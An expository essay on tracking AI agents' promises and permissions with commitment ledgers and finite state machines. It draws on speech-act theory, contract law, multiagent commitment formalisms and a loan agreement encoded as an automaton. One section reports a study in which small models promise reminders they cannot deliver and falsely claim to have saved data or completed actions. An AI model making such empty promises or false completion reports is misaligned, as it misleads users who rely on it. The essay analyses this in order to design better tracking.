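# Can state machines track what AI agents have promised?

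## Promises, permissions and consent, and what it means to track them

A promise is a speech act in which the speaker takes on an obligation to someone else, who gains a claim to what the speaker promised. AI agents now produce promises too. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a calendar, a booking system or an email account, so its output can change things outside the conversation.

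One way to track what an agent has promised is to keep a ledger, a stored list with one entry for each thing the agent owes or is permitted to do. Each entry is always in one of a few fixed states, and it moves between them when something happens, such as a booking going through, a deadline passing or somebody withdrawing a permission. Whether a ledger can represent a promise, and whether it can govern what the agent does afterwards, depends partly on what promises and permissions are.

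Suppose Dana is organizing a meeting, and her AI assistant tells her, "Once the agenda is final, I'll book a quiet room for Friday. If I can't, I'll tell you by noon on Thursday." Dana lets the assistant read her calendar for this purpose.

### What makes it a promise

The assistant never uses the word "promise", but it doesn't need to, because what counts is the kind of act. Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, observed that a person who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" in the right circumstances is making a bet, not describing one, so the sentence is neither true nor false. "I promise" works the same way. Austin held that a promise made in bad faith is still a promise. He objected to the view that the words merely report an inner act of binding oneself, because anyone who wanted an excuse could then use the one Hippolytus gives in Euripides' play, that his tongue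 swore but his heart did not.

Austin called acts whose point is to commit the speaker to a course of action "commissives". He included "promise" and "guarantee", as well as "intend" and "plan", though he doubted that declarations of intention belonged with real undertakings. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, removed "intend" because intending is not a speech act, though expressing an intention usually is. So "I'm planning to book a room" tells Dana about a plan, and if the plan changes, she loses some information but no claim on the speaker. The distinction is less clear than this example suggests. Austin also thought that "I declare my intention" undoubtedly does commit the speaker, and many assistant statements, such as "I'll look into it", fall somewhere between reporting a plan and making a promise.

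Predictions and instructions are easier to separate from promises, provided that one looks past the content. *What is a Speech Act?* (Searle, 1965) shows that a speaker can use the same content, that John will leave the room, to ask a question, make a prediction, give an order or express a wish. Similarly, "There'll be a quiet room free on Friday" is a prediction, and if no room is free, the speaker was mistaken. "Book a quiet room for Friday", from Dana, is an instruction meant to get the assistant to act. Searle could not see that a request by itself puts the hearer under an obligation, so on his view the assistant owes Dana nothing until it agrees, unless it already had a duty to follow her instructions. A ledger entry that holds only "quiet room, Friday" doesn't show whether the room was promised, predicted or requested.

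Promises and instructions also differ from predictions in a way that Searle explained with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list, and a detective follows him, writing down whatever he takes. Both end up with identical lists. If both lists say "bacon" but the man bought pork chops, the detective can fix his mistake by correcting his list, but the shopper has to change what he bought. A prediction is like the detective's list because it has to match what happens, while a promise or instruction is like the shopper's because someone has to make what happens match it.

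A ledger entry records both what was promised and what has happened since. A program may freely correct the entry's state ("pending", "done") to match what happened, but it should not change the content for that reason. If the assistant can find only a noisy room and the entry changes without notice from "quiet room" to "room", the promise has been altered to fit the result.

In Searle's analysis, a promise must also concern the speaker's own future act, the hearer must want that act done, and it must not be obvious that the speaker would do it anyway. The essential condition is that the utterance undertakes an obligation. The word "promise" does not reliably mark a promise. A lecturer who tells a lazy student "I promise you I will give you a failing grade" is issuing a warning, and someone accused of theft who answers "I didn't, I promise you" is emphatically denying it.

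Searle's essential condition depends on what the speaker intends, and he allows that a speaker who can show that the intention was missing has shown that there was no promise. Taken strictly, that makes a language model's promises depend on whether the model has intentions, which nobody can settle by reading a conversation. American contract law uses an outward test. Verkerke's *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts* reprints the 1981 restatement of that law, which defines a promise as a manifestation of intention that would "justify a promisee in understanding that a commitment has been made". Dana is justified in understanding that the agent has made a commitment, whatever goes on inside the model. The outward test is better for a ledger meant to protect people who rely on an agent, because a program or a person can apply it to the words and the circumstances.

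A contract is narrower than a promise. *The American Law Institute's Restatement of the Law of Contracts* (1932), a summary of common-law principles, defines a contract as a promise or set of promises that the law backs with a remedy or recognizes as a duty. To be a contract, an informal promise usually also needs consideration, which is something the other party gives in exchange. The assistant's promise to Dana may therefore not be a contract, but Dana can still fairly complain if the assistant ignores it.

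The Restatement distinguishes promises from statements of intention, opinions and "mere prophecy". It also excludes illusory promises, whose terms leave performance entirely up to the speaker, so a ledger would have nothing to track in "I'll book a room if I decide to". Searle held that nobody can promise another person's act, only to see to it that the person does it. The Restatement is broader in this respect, because it covers any undertaking that something will happen, whoever brings it about. An assistant that tells a customer "a colleague will call you back" has made a promise under the legal definition, but perhaps not under Searle's.

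### Obligation, permission, consent and release

The assistant's obligation is to Dana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes promissory obligations as voluntary and owed only to the person who received the promise, whereas most moral duties, such as the duty not to harm, are owed to everyone. The entry quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that this person gains a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promiser's will in one specific matter. If a friend promises Dana a lift home, Dana, but not a bystander, may require the friend to drive.

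An obligation is something a party must do. A prohibition is something a party must not do, which amounts to an obligation to refrain, and an act is permitted when no prohibition covers it. Deontic logic starts from these links between obligation, prohibition and permission. A commitment is an obligation that one party, the debtor, owes another, the creditor, to bring something about, often once a condition holds. The debtor discharges a commitment by doing what was promised. A commitment can also end by release, when someone entitled to give up the claim does so. That entitlement is called standing, and here Dana has it. If a colleague tells the assistant not to bother about the room, the assistant is still committed unless Dana gave the colleague the power to release it.

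Searle observed that giving permission removes an existing restriction, rather than trying to get someone to do something. An entry that permits the assistant to read Dana's calendar therefore makes sense only if a background rule otherwise forbids it. The relevant kind of permission here is consent, by which a person allows something that would otherwise infringe one of her rights. She usually consents for a purpose, and can usually withdraw her consent.

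Austin listed "consent" both among the acts that exercise a power and among the commissives, and he wondered which class permissions belonged in. His doubt is reasonable, because by consenting Dana both exercises control over her calendar and gives up her right to complain when the assistant opens it. But Dana can ordinarily withdraw her consent alone, whereas the assistant cannot end its promise alone. A ledger therefore has to record who can change each entry's state, as well as the state itself.

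### A very small state machine

A finite state machine is a simple formal model of something whose condition changes with events. KPU's *Automata and Grammars*, a university textbook chapter, defines it as having a limited number of states and possible inputs, and a transition function that gives the next state for each pairing of a state with an input. One state is the start state, and some states count as accepting. Dana's permission needs only two states, "closed" and "open", and three inputs.

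| State now | Dana grants access | Dana withdraws access | The task ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | open | closed | closed |
| open | open | closed | closed |

The machine starts in "closed". If Dana grants access on Monday, withdraws it on Tuesday and grants it again on Wednesday, and the task ends on Friday, the entry changes to open, closed, open and closed. The machine accepts a history only if it ends in an accepting state. If "closed" is the only accepting state, the machine rejects any history that leaves the calendar open after the task ends.

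Black (2005) notes in *deterministic finite state machine*, a dictionary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that some fields require exactly one transition for every pair of state and input. The table meets that requirement. It even has a cell for the case where Dana withdraws access without having given it, and the state stays the same. Filling in every cell is useful because it makes the designer decide how to handle odd cases before they happen.

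The table has no column for "maybe go easy on my calendar", so a person or a program must first decide which input, if any, that remark is. Two states also can't distinguish searching for a free hour on Friday from searching through Dana's medical appointments, although she consented only to what the booking requires. The designer would have to attach the purpose to the entry as data, and something would have to check each read against it.

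### Promises with nothing behind them

A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may not run again until the user writes. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave a name to promises of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out, and measured how often models make them. They gave several models 293 requests such as "remind me", "tell me when" and "remember this", varying whether the model had no tools, basic tools, a scheduler, a memory store, or a way to pass work to human staff.

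Four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of replies when they had no tools and no information about when they would run. In 37.2% of replies, the model promised something impossible in that setup, and in 8.7% it claimed to have already done it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies, mostly avoiding failure by openly declining or telling users how to get the result themselves.

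The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies, including its own, and about half of the requests came from hand-written templates, which led to more failures than real requests did. The small models failed in 26.2% of replies to requests from a collection of voice-assistant commands and in 12.0% of replies to real customer-support requests. Human annotators also found that the judge flagged some harmless replies, but the headline rate is still at least 31.5% after correcting for those. Empty promises look like a common fault of small models that stronger models mostly avoid.

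Adding tools solved only part of the problem. With a scheduler available, the small models' failure rate fell to 14.8%. Some of the remaining failures were promises the models could have kept by using the scheduler. Excluding replies that mainly asked for a missing detail, Tang and colleagues found that the models made no scheduling call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one. With a memory tool, the models told the user in 10.4% of replies that they had saved a preference when they had saved nothing.

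An empty commitment is one the agent could not have kept, unlike a broken promise, which it could have kept but didn't. A ledger might help an agent that forgets its commitments, but it doesn't help one that never runs again unless another program reads the ledger and starts the agent when a commitment comes due.

### The promise to Dana, taken apart

Tang and colleagues draw on earlier theories of commitments between software agents. They write a commitment as a tuple ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩, meaning that once condition φ holds, debtor x owes creditor y the action α within the time window δ, unless ρ releases the debtor. The assistant's two sentences give two such tuples, with the assistant as x and Dana as y in both.

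In the first, φ is that the agenda is final and α is booking a quiet room for Friday. Someone has to decide what counts as final, because an agenda can change after being called final, and the sentence doesn't specify whether this one is final when Dana says so or when people stop editing it. "Quiet" is also vague, since a room beside a lift might be quiet enough for a planning meeting but not for a recorded interview. The assistant didn't state the deadline δ for the booking, though it is presumably some time before the meeting starts.

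In the second tuple, φ is that the assistant cannot book the room, α is telling Dana so, and δ closes at noon on Thursday. This is a fallback duty that takes effect when the main promise cannot be kept, but its deadline can pass before the duty arises. If Dana finishes the agenda at three on Thursday and every quiet room is taken by then, the assistant owes a warning that was due at noon. A sensible person would tell Dana at once, though the promise's wording does not require it.

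The permission to read the calendar is a separate entry. If Dana withdraws it on Wednesday, she has not released the assistant from booking the room, though she may have made the booking harder.

The assistant's ability to keep these promises depends on its setup. It has to notice that the agenda is final and act before noon on Thursday, possibly without a message from Dana in between. If it runs only when she writes, it may have made two promises it couldn't keep. It also can't keep the booking promise if only the building manager can assign rooms and it has no way to pass on the request.

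Three questions about a ledger for Dana's assistant need separate answers. The first is whether the record matches what the assistant promised. An entry that reads "book a room for Friday" has dropped the word "quiet", and later processing can't recover it, however careful it is. The second is whether the program draws the right conclusions from the record. It could store both promises perfectly, mark the booking as failed, and close the matter without deriving that the assistant now owes Dana a message. The third is whether the assistant acts on the record. The ledger may correctly show a message due by noon while the assistant sends nothing.

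Tang and colleagues added a short paragraph to the prompt that told the small models when they would run and what they could do between messages. When the models had no tools, the failure rate fell from 45.9% to 25.0%. When they had a scheduler, a similar paragraph did not change the failure rate, and the models were no more likely to back their promises with a scheduling call.

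## The states of a single commitment

Dana's permission needed only two states. The assistant's promise to book her a room needs more, because it can end in several ways, with different consequences for them. If the assistant never books a room, Dana can complain, unless she told it to stop looking. Researchers who study multiagent systems, in which separately built programs interact, have worked on such states since the 1990s.

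Singh's *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (1999) describes a commitment as a relation between a debtor, a creditor, a result the debtor is to bring about, and a "context group". The context group is the organization or society whose norms apply and which settles disputes. Later papers usually leave out the group and add a condition, which gives C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). The booking promise becomes C(assistant, Dana, the agenda is final, Dana has a quiet room for Friday).

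Singh wanted people to judge the result by the state of the world, not by anyone's opinion of it, unless the commitment is about an opinion. Committing to make the sky green differs from committing to make it look green to the creditor. Likewise, "the room is quiet" and "Dana finds the room quiet" are different results, so whoever writes the entry has to pick one.

### Six operations

The debtor creates a commitment and can later discharge it. The debtor can also cancel it, or back out, subject to any rules the group has about cancelling. The creditor or the group can release the debtor, though people can dispute who is entitled to do so. Singh counted release as neither success nor failure. Delegation replaces the debtor, while assignment replaces the creditor, as when Dana hands the meeting to a colleague and the assistant then owes the colleague the room.

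Singh noted that people can typically perform all of these operations except discharge just by saying so. This exception matters a lot for AI agents, because a ledger that moved an entry to "discharged" whenever the agent wrote "Done!" would record false reports, such as those Tang and colleagues found, as kept promises. Confirmation should come from the booking system instead.

### How events start and end commitments

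Yolum and Singh (2002), in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, defined the operations in the event calculus, a logic for working out what is true at what time. In this logic, events initiate and terminate "fluents", which are properties that can hold at one time and not at another. A fluent holds at a given time if an earlier event initiated it and no event since then has terminated it.

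Yolum and Singh treated commitments as fluents, so a commitment persists by default until something ends it. They wrote CC(x, y, p, q) for a conditional commitment, in which x will owe y the result q if p comes true, and C(x, y, q) for an unconditional one. Three rules cover the ordinary course of events:

- If p comes true while CC(x, y, p, q) holds, the conditional commitment ends and C(x, y, q) begins.
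- If q comes true while C(x, y, q) holds, that commitment ends.
- If q comes true while CC(x, y, p, q) holds and p is still false, the conditional commitment ends and x owes nothing more.

Under the last rule, the assistant can keep its promise by booking a quiet room on Monday, before the agenda is final. That is fine if Dana just wants a room. But she may have wanted the assistant to wait because the agenda determines how many people will come. In that case, the result in the entry should have been a quiet room big enough for everyone on the final agenda.

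Yolum and Singh's main example is NetBill, a protocol for buying goods online. The customer normally asks for a quote and accepts it before the merchant sends anything. Yolum and Singh also wanted to let a merchant send software unasked, as a trial. This creates a conditional commitment that if the customer pays, the merchant will send a receipt containing the key that unlocks the software. Payment makes the commitment unconditional, and sending the receipt ends it. A state machine that only lists the permitted order of messages would reject this exchange because it lacks a quote, even though nobody has done anything wrong.

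They called a run of the protocol complete when no unconditional commitment is left open, and treated an incomplete run as a sign that someone has failed to comply. Without deadlines, this test is hard to apply to an assistant that is still running, since an open commitment may be one it hasn't got to yet.

Fornara and Colombetti (2002), in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, addressed open settings such as the internet, where different people design the agents. They made the commitment a data object. According to Agent Communications Vault's summary of their model, *A Commitment-Based Approach to Agent Communication*, the object's fields include an identifier, debtor, creditor, content, condition and current state. The state can be empty, precommitment, conditional, active, fulfilled, violated or cancelled.

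So their model stores the state explicitly and has a separate state for broken commitments. The precommitment, which arises when one party asks another for a commitment, is also useful. Dana's "Book a quiet room for Friday" would create one, so the ledger can record her request without treating it as a promise the assistant has already made.

### A transition table for Dana's room

The table below combines these ideas. "Active" means the condition has come true and the debtor now owes the result. Many papers call this state "detached".

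| Event | If not yet made | If conditional | If active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debtor makes the promise | conditional, or active if the condition already holds | conditional | active |
| Condition comes true | not yet made | active | active |
| Result comes true | not yet made | discharged | discharged |
| Time for the condition runs out | not yet made | expired | active |
| Time for the result runs out | not yet made | expired | violated |
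| Creditor releases the debtor | not yet made | released | released |
| Debtor cancels | not yet made | cancelled | violated |

The other five states (discharged, expired, released, cancelled and violated) are final, and no event changes them.

Suppose the meeting starts at ten on Friday and both time limits expire then. The assistant makes its promise on Monday, so the entry starts as conditional.

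- **Kept:** Dana finishes the agenda on Tuesday and the entry becomes active. On Wednesday the booking system confirms a quiet room, and the entry becomes discharged.
- **Expired:** Dana never finishes the agenda. At ten on Friday the entry becomes expired, and the assistant has broken no promise.
- **Released:** Dana finishes the agenda on Tuesday, but on Wednesday she decides to meet online and tells the assistant not to bother. The entry goes from active to released.
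- **Violated:** Dana finishes the agenda on Tuesday and the assistant has no room by ten on Friday.

The cancellation row follows the lifecycle in Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh (2013), *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, which also has a "pending" state for suspended commitments. Letting the debtor back out freely before the condition holds makes sense for a shop's offer that nobody has taken up, but less sense for Dana, who may have stopped looking for a room on Monday because of the promise. Her entry should probably read "violated" instead of "cancelled" unless the assistant had reserved the right to cancel. Singh's framework allows for this because each commitment can have its own cancellation rule, from "never" to "at will".

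The assistant's other promise, to warn Dana by noon on Thursday if it can't book a room, needs a separate entry. This duty has to start when the search fails, so the ledger needs an event for "no quiet room available", and something has to detect it. The duty can't start when the booking entry becomes violated, because that happens only at ten on Friday, when a warning is useless. Linking entries in that way can work well in other cases. *Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) gives the example of a merchant who owes a refund of 110% within nine days of failing to ship.

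### Deadlines

Cupid is a language for specifying commitments in which a designer can attach a time window to each event, such as "shipment within five days of payment". If the assistant says "I'll book a room" with no time limit, the entry can never become violated. A deadline may also never arrive if it depends on an event that never happens. Chopra and Singh proved that a designer can avoid both problems by making every deadline finite and counting it from the commitment's creation or, for the result's deadline, from the moment the commitment's condition came true.

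Fixed clock times can also cause trouble. In the earlier case, every quiet room is gone by the time Dana finishes the agenda at three on Thursday. According to the table, the warning entry expired at noon, so the assistant owes her no warning. But under Cupid's definitions, the assistant breaks the warning promise at three, as soon as the duty arises. A promise to tell her "within an hour of finding that I can't book a room" would avoid the problem.

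### Messages that cross

Dana and the assistant may each keep a log, and the two logs can differ because messages take time to arrive. Suppose she writes "Forget the room" while the assistant's confirmation is on its way to her. Her copy of the entry ends as released because the release comes first in her log, but the assistant's copy ends as discharged because the booking comes first in its log.

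*Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009) defines parties as aligned if the debtor's log implies every commitment that the creditor's log implies. The two would still count as aligned by this definition, because neither log implies that the assistant still owes anything. But if the room has a cancellation fee, the order of events may affect who should pay it, so the ledger should keep the times of both events as well as the final state.

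A worse case arises when one party cancels a commitment before learning that the other has met its condition. In one of Chopra and Singh's examples, a bookseller offers Alice a book for $12, then cancels the offer while her payment is on its way. According to her log he owes her the book, but according to his she paid too late. Chopra and Singh saw no fundamental reason to prefer either view, so the parties have to agree beforehand which event takes priority. If payment does, the bookseller must renew his commitment when the money arrives, and if cancellation does, Alice must release him.

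Sometimes only one party sees an event. Alice has promised to meet Bob at the lake if the sky is clear, but she is in a basement and can't see it. Chopra and Singh require the creditor to report that a condition has come true, and the debtor to report that the result has come about. If Dana's assistant can read the calendar but not the agenda, it is in Alice's position, and Dana has to tell it that the agenda is final.

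With these rules and a few others, they proved that the parties are aligned whenever every message has arrived and everyone has sent the required reports. The proof assumes that no messages get lost and that messages from one sender to one receiver arrive in the order they were sent.

### Telling similar promises apart

Another of their rules is that repeating an offer has no effect once the other party has rejected it. This prevents confusion when a rejection crosses with a repeated offer, but it means that a new offer needs something to distinguish it from a repeat. If Dana releases the assistant on Wednesday and asks again on Thursday, the new promise may have the same wording as the old one, and a ledger that matched entries by wording would ignore it.

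She may also have two meetings on Friday, each with its own promised room. One booking confirmation should not discharge both entries. To prevent this, Yolum and Singh added a transaction number to each fluent. Cupid uses database keys to give each payment and each delivery its own number. The delivery record can then include the number of the payment it corresponds to. Each of Dana's booking confirmations could likewise include the calendar number of its meeting.

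Chopra and Singh prefer to number the underlying events rather than the commitments, because numbered commitments make some inferences harder. If a bookseller owes Alice one book once she pays $12, and another book for the same payment, then he owes her both books for that payment. If each commitment has its own number, a program needs an extra mechanism to relate the combined commitment to the other two.

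### Computing the state from a log

A ledger can compute states instead of storing them. In Cupid, the database holds only events, and a program queries them to find a commitment's status. For example, a commitment is violated if the database records that it was created and its condition was met, but doesn't record the promised result within the time allowed. It is expired if the database records its creation but the condition was not met in time.

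Computing the state with a query, instead of storing it, helps when information arrives late. Suppose the booking system confirmed a room on Thursday, but the confirmation reaches the ledger only on Friday afternoon. A stored state would already have changed to "violated", and the table has no transition from there to "discharged". A query that uses the time of the booking would now return "discharged".

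But Cupid's queries can return more than one status for the same commitment. If the assistant books a room early and Dana never finishes the agenda, the commitment is both discharged and expired. A program that needs a single status has to pick one, for instance whichever came first.

Each party also still runs the queries on its own log. In *Tosca*, King, Günay and colleagues (2017) consider a merchant who promises delivery within a fixed time of payment and uses a separate shipper. If the goods arrive late, the customer's log shows a violation, but the merchant can't see it because the shipper reports only to the customer. The Tosca method takes a commitment and an existing message protocol and automatically adds the messages the parties need to forward to one another so that they can reach compatible conclusions.

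### Why the record leaves out intentions

These systems record what happened between the parties, not what the debtor privately meant to do. Some earlier theories defined commitments through mutual belief, in which each agent believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on without end. Singh argued that programs can't achieve mutual belief without strong simplifying assumptions, and that commitments don't need it. If a professor mails a student an offer of a research assistantship, the professor is committed as soon as the letter is in the post, before the student believes anything about it, and anyone who has the letter can prove the commitment.

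Public records also let outsiders check whether an agent has complied. Yolum and Singh wanted to detect a broken commitment without examining the agent's reasoning or source code. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2019) made this a design constraint in *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems*, requiring that anything that changes what the parties owe be a message that an agent has sent or received, or follow from such messages. This fits the legal test for a promise, which also depends on outward conduct. But if the assistant quietly gives up on the room, the entry stays active until the deadline passes or the assistant tells someone.

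### Passing the job to another agent

Suppose the assistant asks a program run by the building manager to book the room. If delegation simply replaces the debtor, the building's program owes Dana the room, possibly without having agreed to anything. Promise theory, which its developers first used to model self-managing software, rules this out. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, gives its basic principle as "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent other than itself." Burgess gives the causal reason that an independent agent controls only its own behavior. The assistant can promise to ask the building's program, check the answer and tell Dana if the request fails, but only the building's program can promise to book the room.

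Some work on commitments uses a similar arrangement. In Singh's 1999 list, the new debtor or the group carries out a delegation, although Yolum and Singh later gave that power to the original debtor. In Chopra and Singh's 2009 version, delegation is an instruction to the new party, which must then make its own commitment. The original debtor also remains committed unless it separately cancels. Singh's 2019 lecture slides, *Service-Oriented Computing*, also keep the original debtor ultimately responsible.

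A ledger can represent this with two linked entries, one for what the building's program owes the assistant and one for what the assistant owes Dana. If the building's program fails, Dana can still hold the assistant to its promise.

Burgess also concludes that the receiver of a service is responsible for securing it (the "Downstream Principle"), for example by accepting several offers in case one fails. An AI agent is therefore responsible for acting on what its language model recommends, and the end user is ultimately responsible for using the whole chain. Each agent also judges for itself whether a promise was kept.

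This is good advice for the assistant, which should have somewhere else to look for rooms. It is less convincing as an account of what the assistant owes Dana, because the promise was meant to let her stop looking herself. An agent can also owe something it doesn't fully control. For example, a restaurant that takes a booking for a fish dinner owes its guests the dinner, even though it can't control whether the fish arrives.

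### A system with nine statuses

*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses linked commitments to coordinate teams of language-model agents without a central manager. An agent that wants help opens a record containing the outcome it wants, the terms and a status. If another agent accepts, it must deliver the outcome, and the agent that delegated the task must monitor progress and step in when something fails. An agent can delegate part of its task but keeps its duty to whoever gave it the task.

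| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Requested | The delegating agent has proposed the task, and nobody owes anything yet |
| Agreed | The other agent has accepted |
| Detached | The condition holds, so the duty is active |
| Executing | Work has started |
| Discharged | The delegating agent has checked the outcome against the agreed criteria |
| Violated | The delegating agent has verified a missed outcome or a broken constraint |
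| Cancelled | The delegating agent has ended the commitment before verified completion |
| Released | The delegating agent has freed the other agent without recording a violation |
| Expired | The time ran out before the parties resolved the commitment |

"Cancelled" means something different here than in Singh's work, where the debtor cancels. "Expired" is also broader here than in the table for Dana's room, where an active commitment counts as violated when time runs out.

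Each transition has a guard, a check that must succeed before the status changes. Every event must include who caused it, which version of the agreement it concerns and what evidence supports it. A duplicate message has no further effect, and a message about an outdated version produces an error. If the evidence of completion is too weak, the commitment stays open, because that alone does not prove a violation.

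Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on teams of sixteen agents. When a test involved tools, they divided them among the agents so that no agent could finish a task alone. The largest gain was on Claw-Eval, a set of 300 office-style and other practical tasks, some with injected failures. With Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the system scored 63.0, 18.7 points above the best competing method. In the other comparisons that involved tools, its lead ranged from 1.9 to 7.5 points.

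They also computed a "responsibility score", the average of four percentages. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, agents reported 100% of the failures they met and changed course after 99% of them. Of those changes, 67% fixed or got around the problem, and the average task completion score was 65.4%. The responsibility score was 82.8, which was 10.2 points above the best competitor's. Removing the commitment lifecycle lowered it to 47.8, a bigger drop than from removing any other component, and lowered the Claw-Eval score from 72.8 to 56.6.

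These results are good evidence that explicit states help agents work together and recover from failures, but they don't show whether agents did what they had promised. The completion score is based on the benchmark's own marking scheme, not on the terms the agents agreed with each other, and the other three percentages measure only how agents respond to failures. An agent that promised a quiet room, reported every failed search and then got around the problem by booking a noisy one could score full marks on those three.

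## Writing a whole agreement as a machine

An agreement usually contains several promises that depend on one another. For example, a borrower owes repayments only after the lender has paid out the loan, and missing one repayment can make the rest due immediately. A designer can describe the whole agreement with a single machine instead of giving each promise its own entry. Flood and Goodenough did this for a short loan agreement in *Contract as Automaton* (2015). They argued that a well-written financial contract is already a finite state machine, written in legal language.

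### A loan in 27 states

In the agreement, if the borrower asks for $1,000 on June 1, 2014, the bank must lend it by the next day. The borrower repays $550 on June 1, 2015 and $525 a year later. Until then, the borrower must pay its taxes on time and keep its assets above its liabilities. If it misses a payment, breaks one of these conditions or files for bankruptcy, the bank can give notice, and the borrower has two days to fix the problem. If it doesn't, everything it still owes becomes due immediately.

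Flood and Goodenough wrote this as a deterministic finite automaton, a finite state machine in which each event in a given state leads to exactly one next state. It has 27 states, including three end states ("fulfilled", "litigation" and "cancelled"). Its alphabet, the set of events it recognizes, consists of 20 events, labeled A to T.

Some of the transitions around the first repayment are:

| State now | Event | Next state |
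|---|---|---|
| Principal requested | F: bank advances $1,000 | Payment 1 accruing |
| Principal requested | B: a day passes | Lender in default |
| Payment 1 accruing | G: June 1, 2015 passes | Payment 1 due |
| Payment 1 due | Q: borrower pays $550 | Payment 2 accruing |
| Payment 1 due | B: a day passes | Payment 1 missed |
| Payment 1 missed | K: bank gives notice | Borrower notified |
| Borrower notified | Q: borrower pays $550 | Payment 2 accruing |
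| Borrower notified | O: two days pass | All payments due |
| All payments due | S: borrower pays $1,075 | Fulfilled |
| All payments due | B: a day passes | Crisis |

If all goes well, the parties sign, the borrower asks for the money, the bank advances it, the first due date passes, the borrower pays $550, the second due date passes and the borrower pays $525. Flood and Goodenough call this sequence, written ACFGQPR, the "happy path". If the borrower repays nothing and the bank sues, the sequence might be ACFGBKOBD.

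They also condensed the machine into a regular expression, a compact pattern that describes the event sequences leading to an end state. Of its 109 symbols, 82 are in the parts for defaults, so most of the work in writing such an agreement goes into planning for things that may never happen.

### The event nobody planned for

To fill in the table, someone has to decide what happens if the borrower has asked for the money and a day passes without the bank paying. The agreement obliges the bank to pay by June 2, but its section on default covers only the borrower. It includes no procedure for the borrower to complain and no grace period for the bank.

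Flood and Goodenough added a state for the lender's default, which ends with a lawsuit, a mutual cancellation or the expiry of the time limit for suing. A program on the website of SWI-Prolog, a logic programming system, expresses the same loan as rules. Its programmers marked the rule for the lender's default "not in contract, but in DFA" (deterministic finite automaton).

The new state raises the question of what should happen if the bank pays a day late. The table leaves the machine in "lender in default", so the borrower has the money but the machine never reaches a state in which repayments fall due. The parties would probably want either to start the loan late or to let the borrower refuse it. Writing out the table shows that the agreement needs a rule here, which the parties have to choose.

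### What the checks establish

The full table has 540 cells, one for each pair of state and event. Each cell contains exactly one result, often "no change", so the machine is complete and deterministic. A program can easily check both properties.

A determinism check can reveal conflicting clauses. Holmes and Beigi (2023), in *A Transaction Represented with Weighted Finite-State Transducers*, give the example of a contract that requires payment within ten days of delivery but also gives the buyer more than ten days to inspect faulty goods. If the inspection runs past the tenth day, one clause leads to "payment due" and the other to "nonconforming goods", so the same event has two results. The check finds the conflict only if whoever encoded the clauses treated them as responses to the same event.

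Holmes and Beigi also encoded a longer manufacturing agreement and confirmed that it was deterministic. But 27 sections of that contract come into play only through a single state called "litigation", so the check couldn't reveal a conflict among them.

A table can also pass both checks and still contain wrong answers, as the loan table does. Suppose the borrower pays the first $550 a day late, before the bank has given notice. The machine is in the state "payment 1 missed", where a payment changes nothing. If the bank then gives notice and two days pass, the machine moves to "all payments due", where the borrower owes $1,075, including the $550 it has already paid.

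Unpaid taxes cause another error. Suppose the bank gives notice of a tax default on May 31, 2015, and the borrower pays the tax on June 2. The machine then returns to "payment 1 accruing", which leads to "payment 1 due" only when June 1, 2015 passes. That date has already passed, so the first repayment never becomes due.

The list of events also contains a mistake. It defines the event for the borrower's warranty as assets exceeding liabilities, which is what the borrower promised, but the table treats that event as a default. A program that applied the definition literally would put the borrower in default when it was solvent.

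A completeness check also covers only the events in the machine's alphabet. The loan has events for payments of exactly $550, $525 and $1,075, but none for a payment of $300, and checking every cell in the transition table can't reveal that an event is missing from it.

Clack (2021), in *Languages for Smart and Computable Contracts*, distinguishes verification, which checks that code is technically correct, from validation, which checks that it is faithful to the agreement. Checking that a state machine is complete and deterministic is part of verification. Validation is often much harder because it requires someone who understands both the code and the whole agreement, including terms the parties never wrote down.

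### Too many states

The tax error occurs because the machine can be in only one state at a time. While it records an unpaid tax, it can't also record that a repayment has fallen due unless it has a separate state for that combination. Flood and Goodenough assumed that two defaults never occur at once, but noted that extra states could cover the cases where they do.

But independent duties multiply the number of states. Ten commitments that can each be in one of five states have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. With the eight states in the table for Dana's room, they would have more than a billion.

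Sums of money are just as awkward to represent. If the borrower could repay any amount at any time, a machine tracking a debt of up to $1,075 to the cent would need 107,501 states for the balance alone.

A finite machine also can't count without limit. Suppose a depot lends out crates and needs to know when they have all come back. If its machine has n states, at least two of the n + 1 cases in which the depot has lent 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n crates must leave the machine in the same state. The machine will then respond identically to the same returns in both cases, so in at least one it will be wrong about when the last crate is back.

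In practice, this proof matters less than the number of combinations. Real agreements have a limited number of payments, and an assistant makes a limited number of promises, but nobody can write or review a table with ten million rows.

### Ways to keep the description small

The simplest remedy is to give each commitment its own machine, as a ledger with one entry per promise does. Ten machines with five states each need only 50 states in total. The designer still has to specify how the commitments affect one another, for example that a missed repayment makes the next one due. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (2023) shows how to build an automaton from a contract, with one state for satisfaction and one for violation, and how to combine automata by running them in step. A program that looks for bad combinations of states may still have to search a great many.

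Petri nets are another way to represent several things at once. A Petri net has places that hold tokens, and transitions that remove tokens from some places and add them to others. Each commitment can have its own token, and a transition that needs tokens from two places can represent a step with two requirements, such as a final agenda and a free room. A place that can hold any number of tokens can also count crates. *Legal Compliance Evaluation of Smart Contracts Generated By Large Language Models* (2025) uses Petri nets to model both a legal contract and the code a language model wrote from it, so that a program can compare their behavior.

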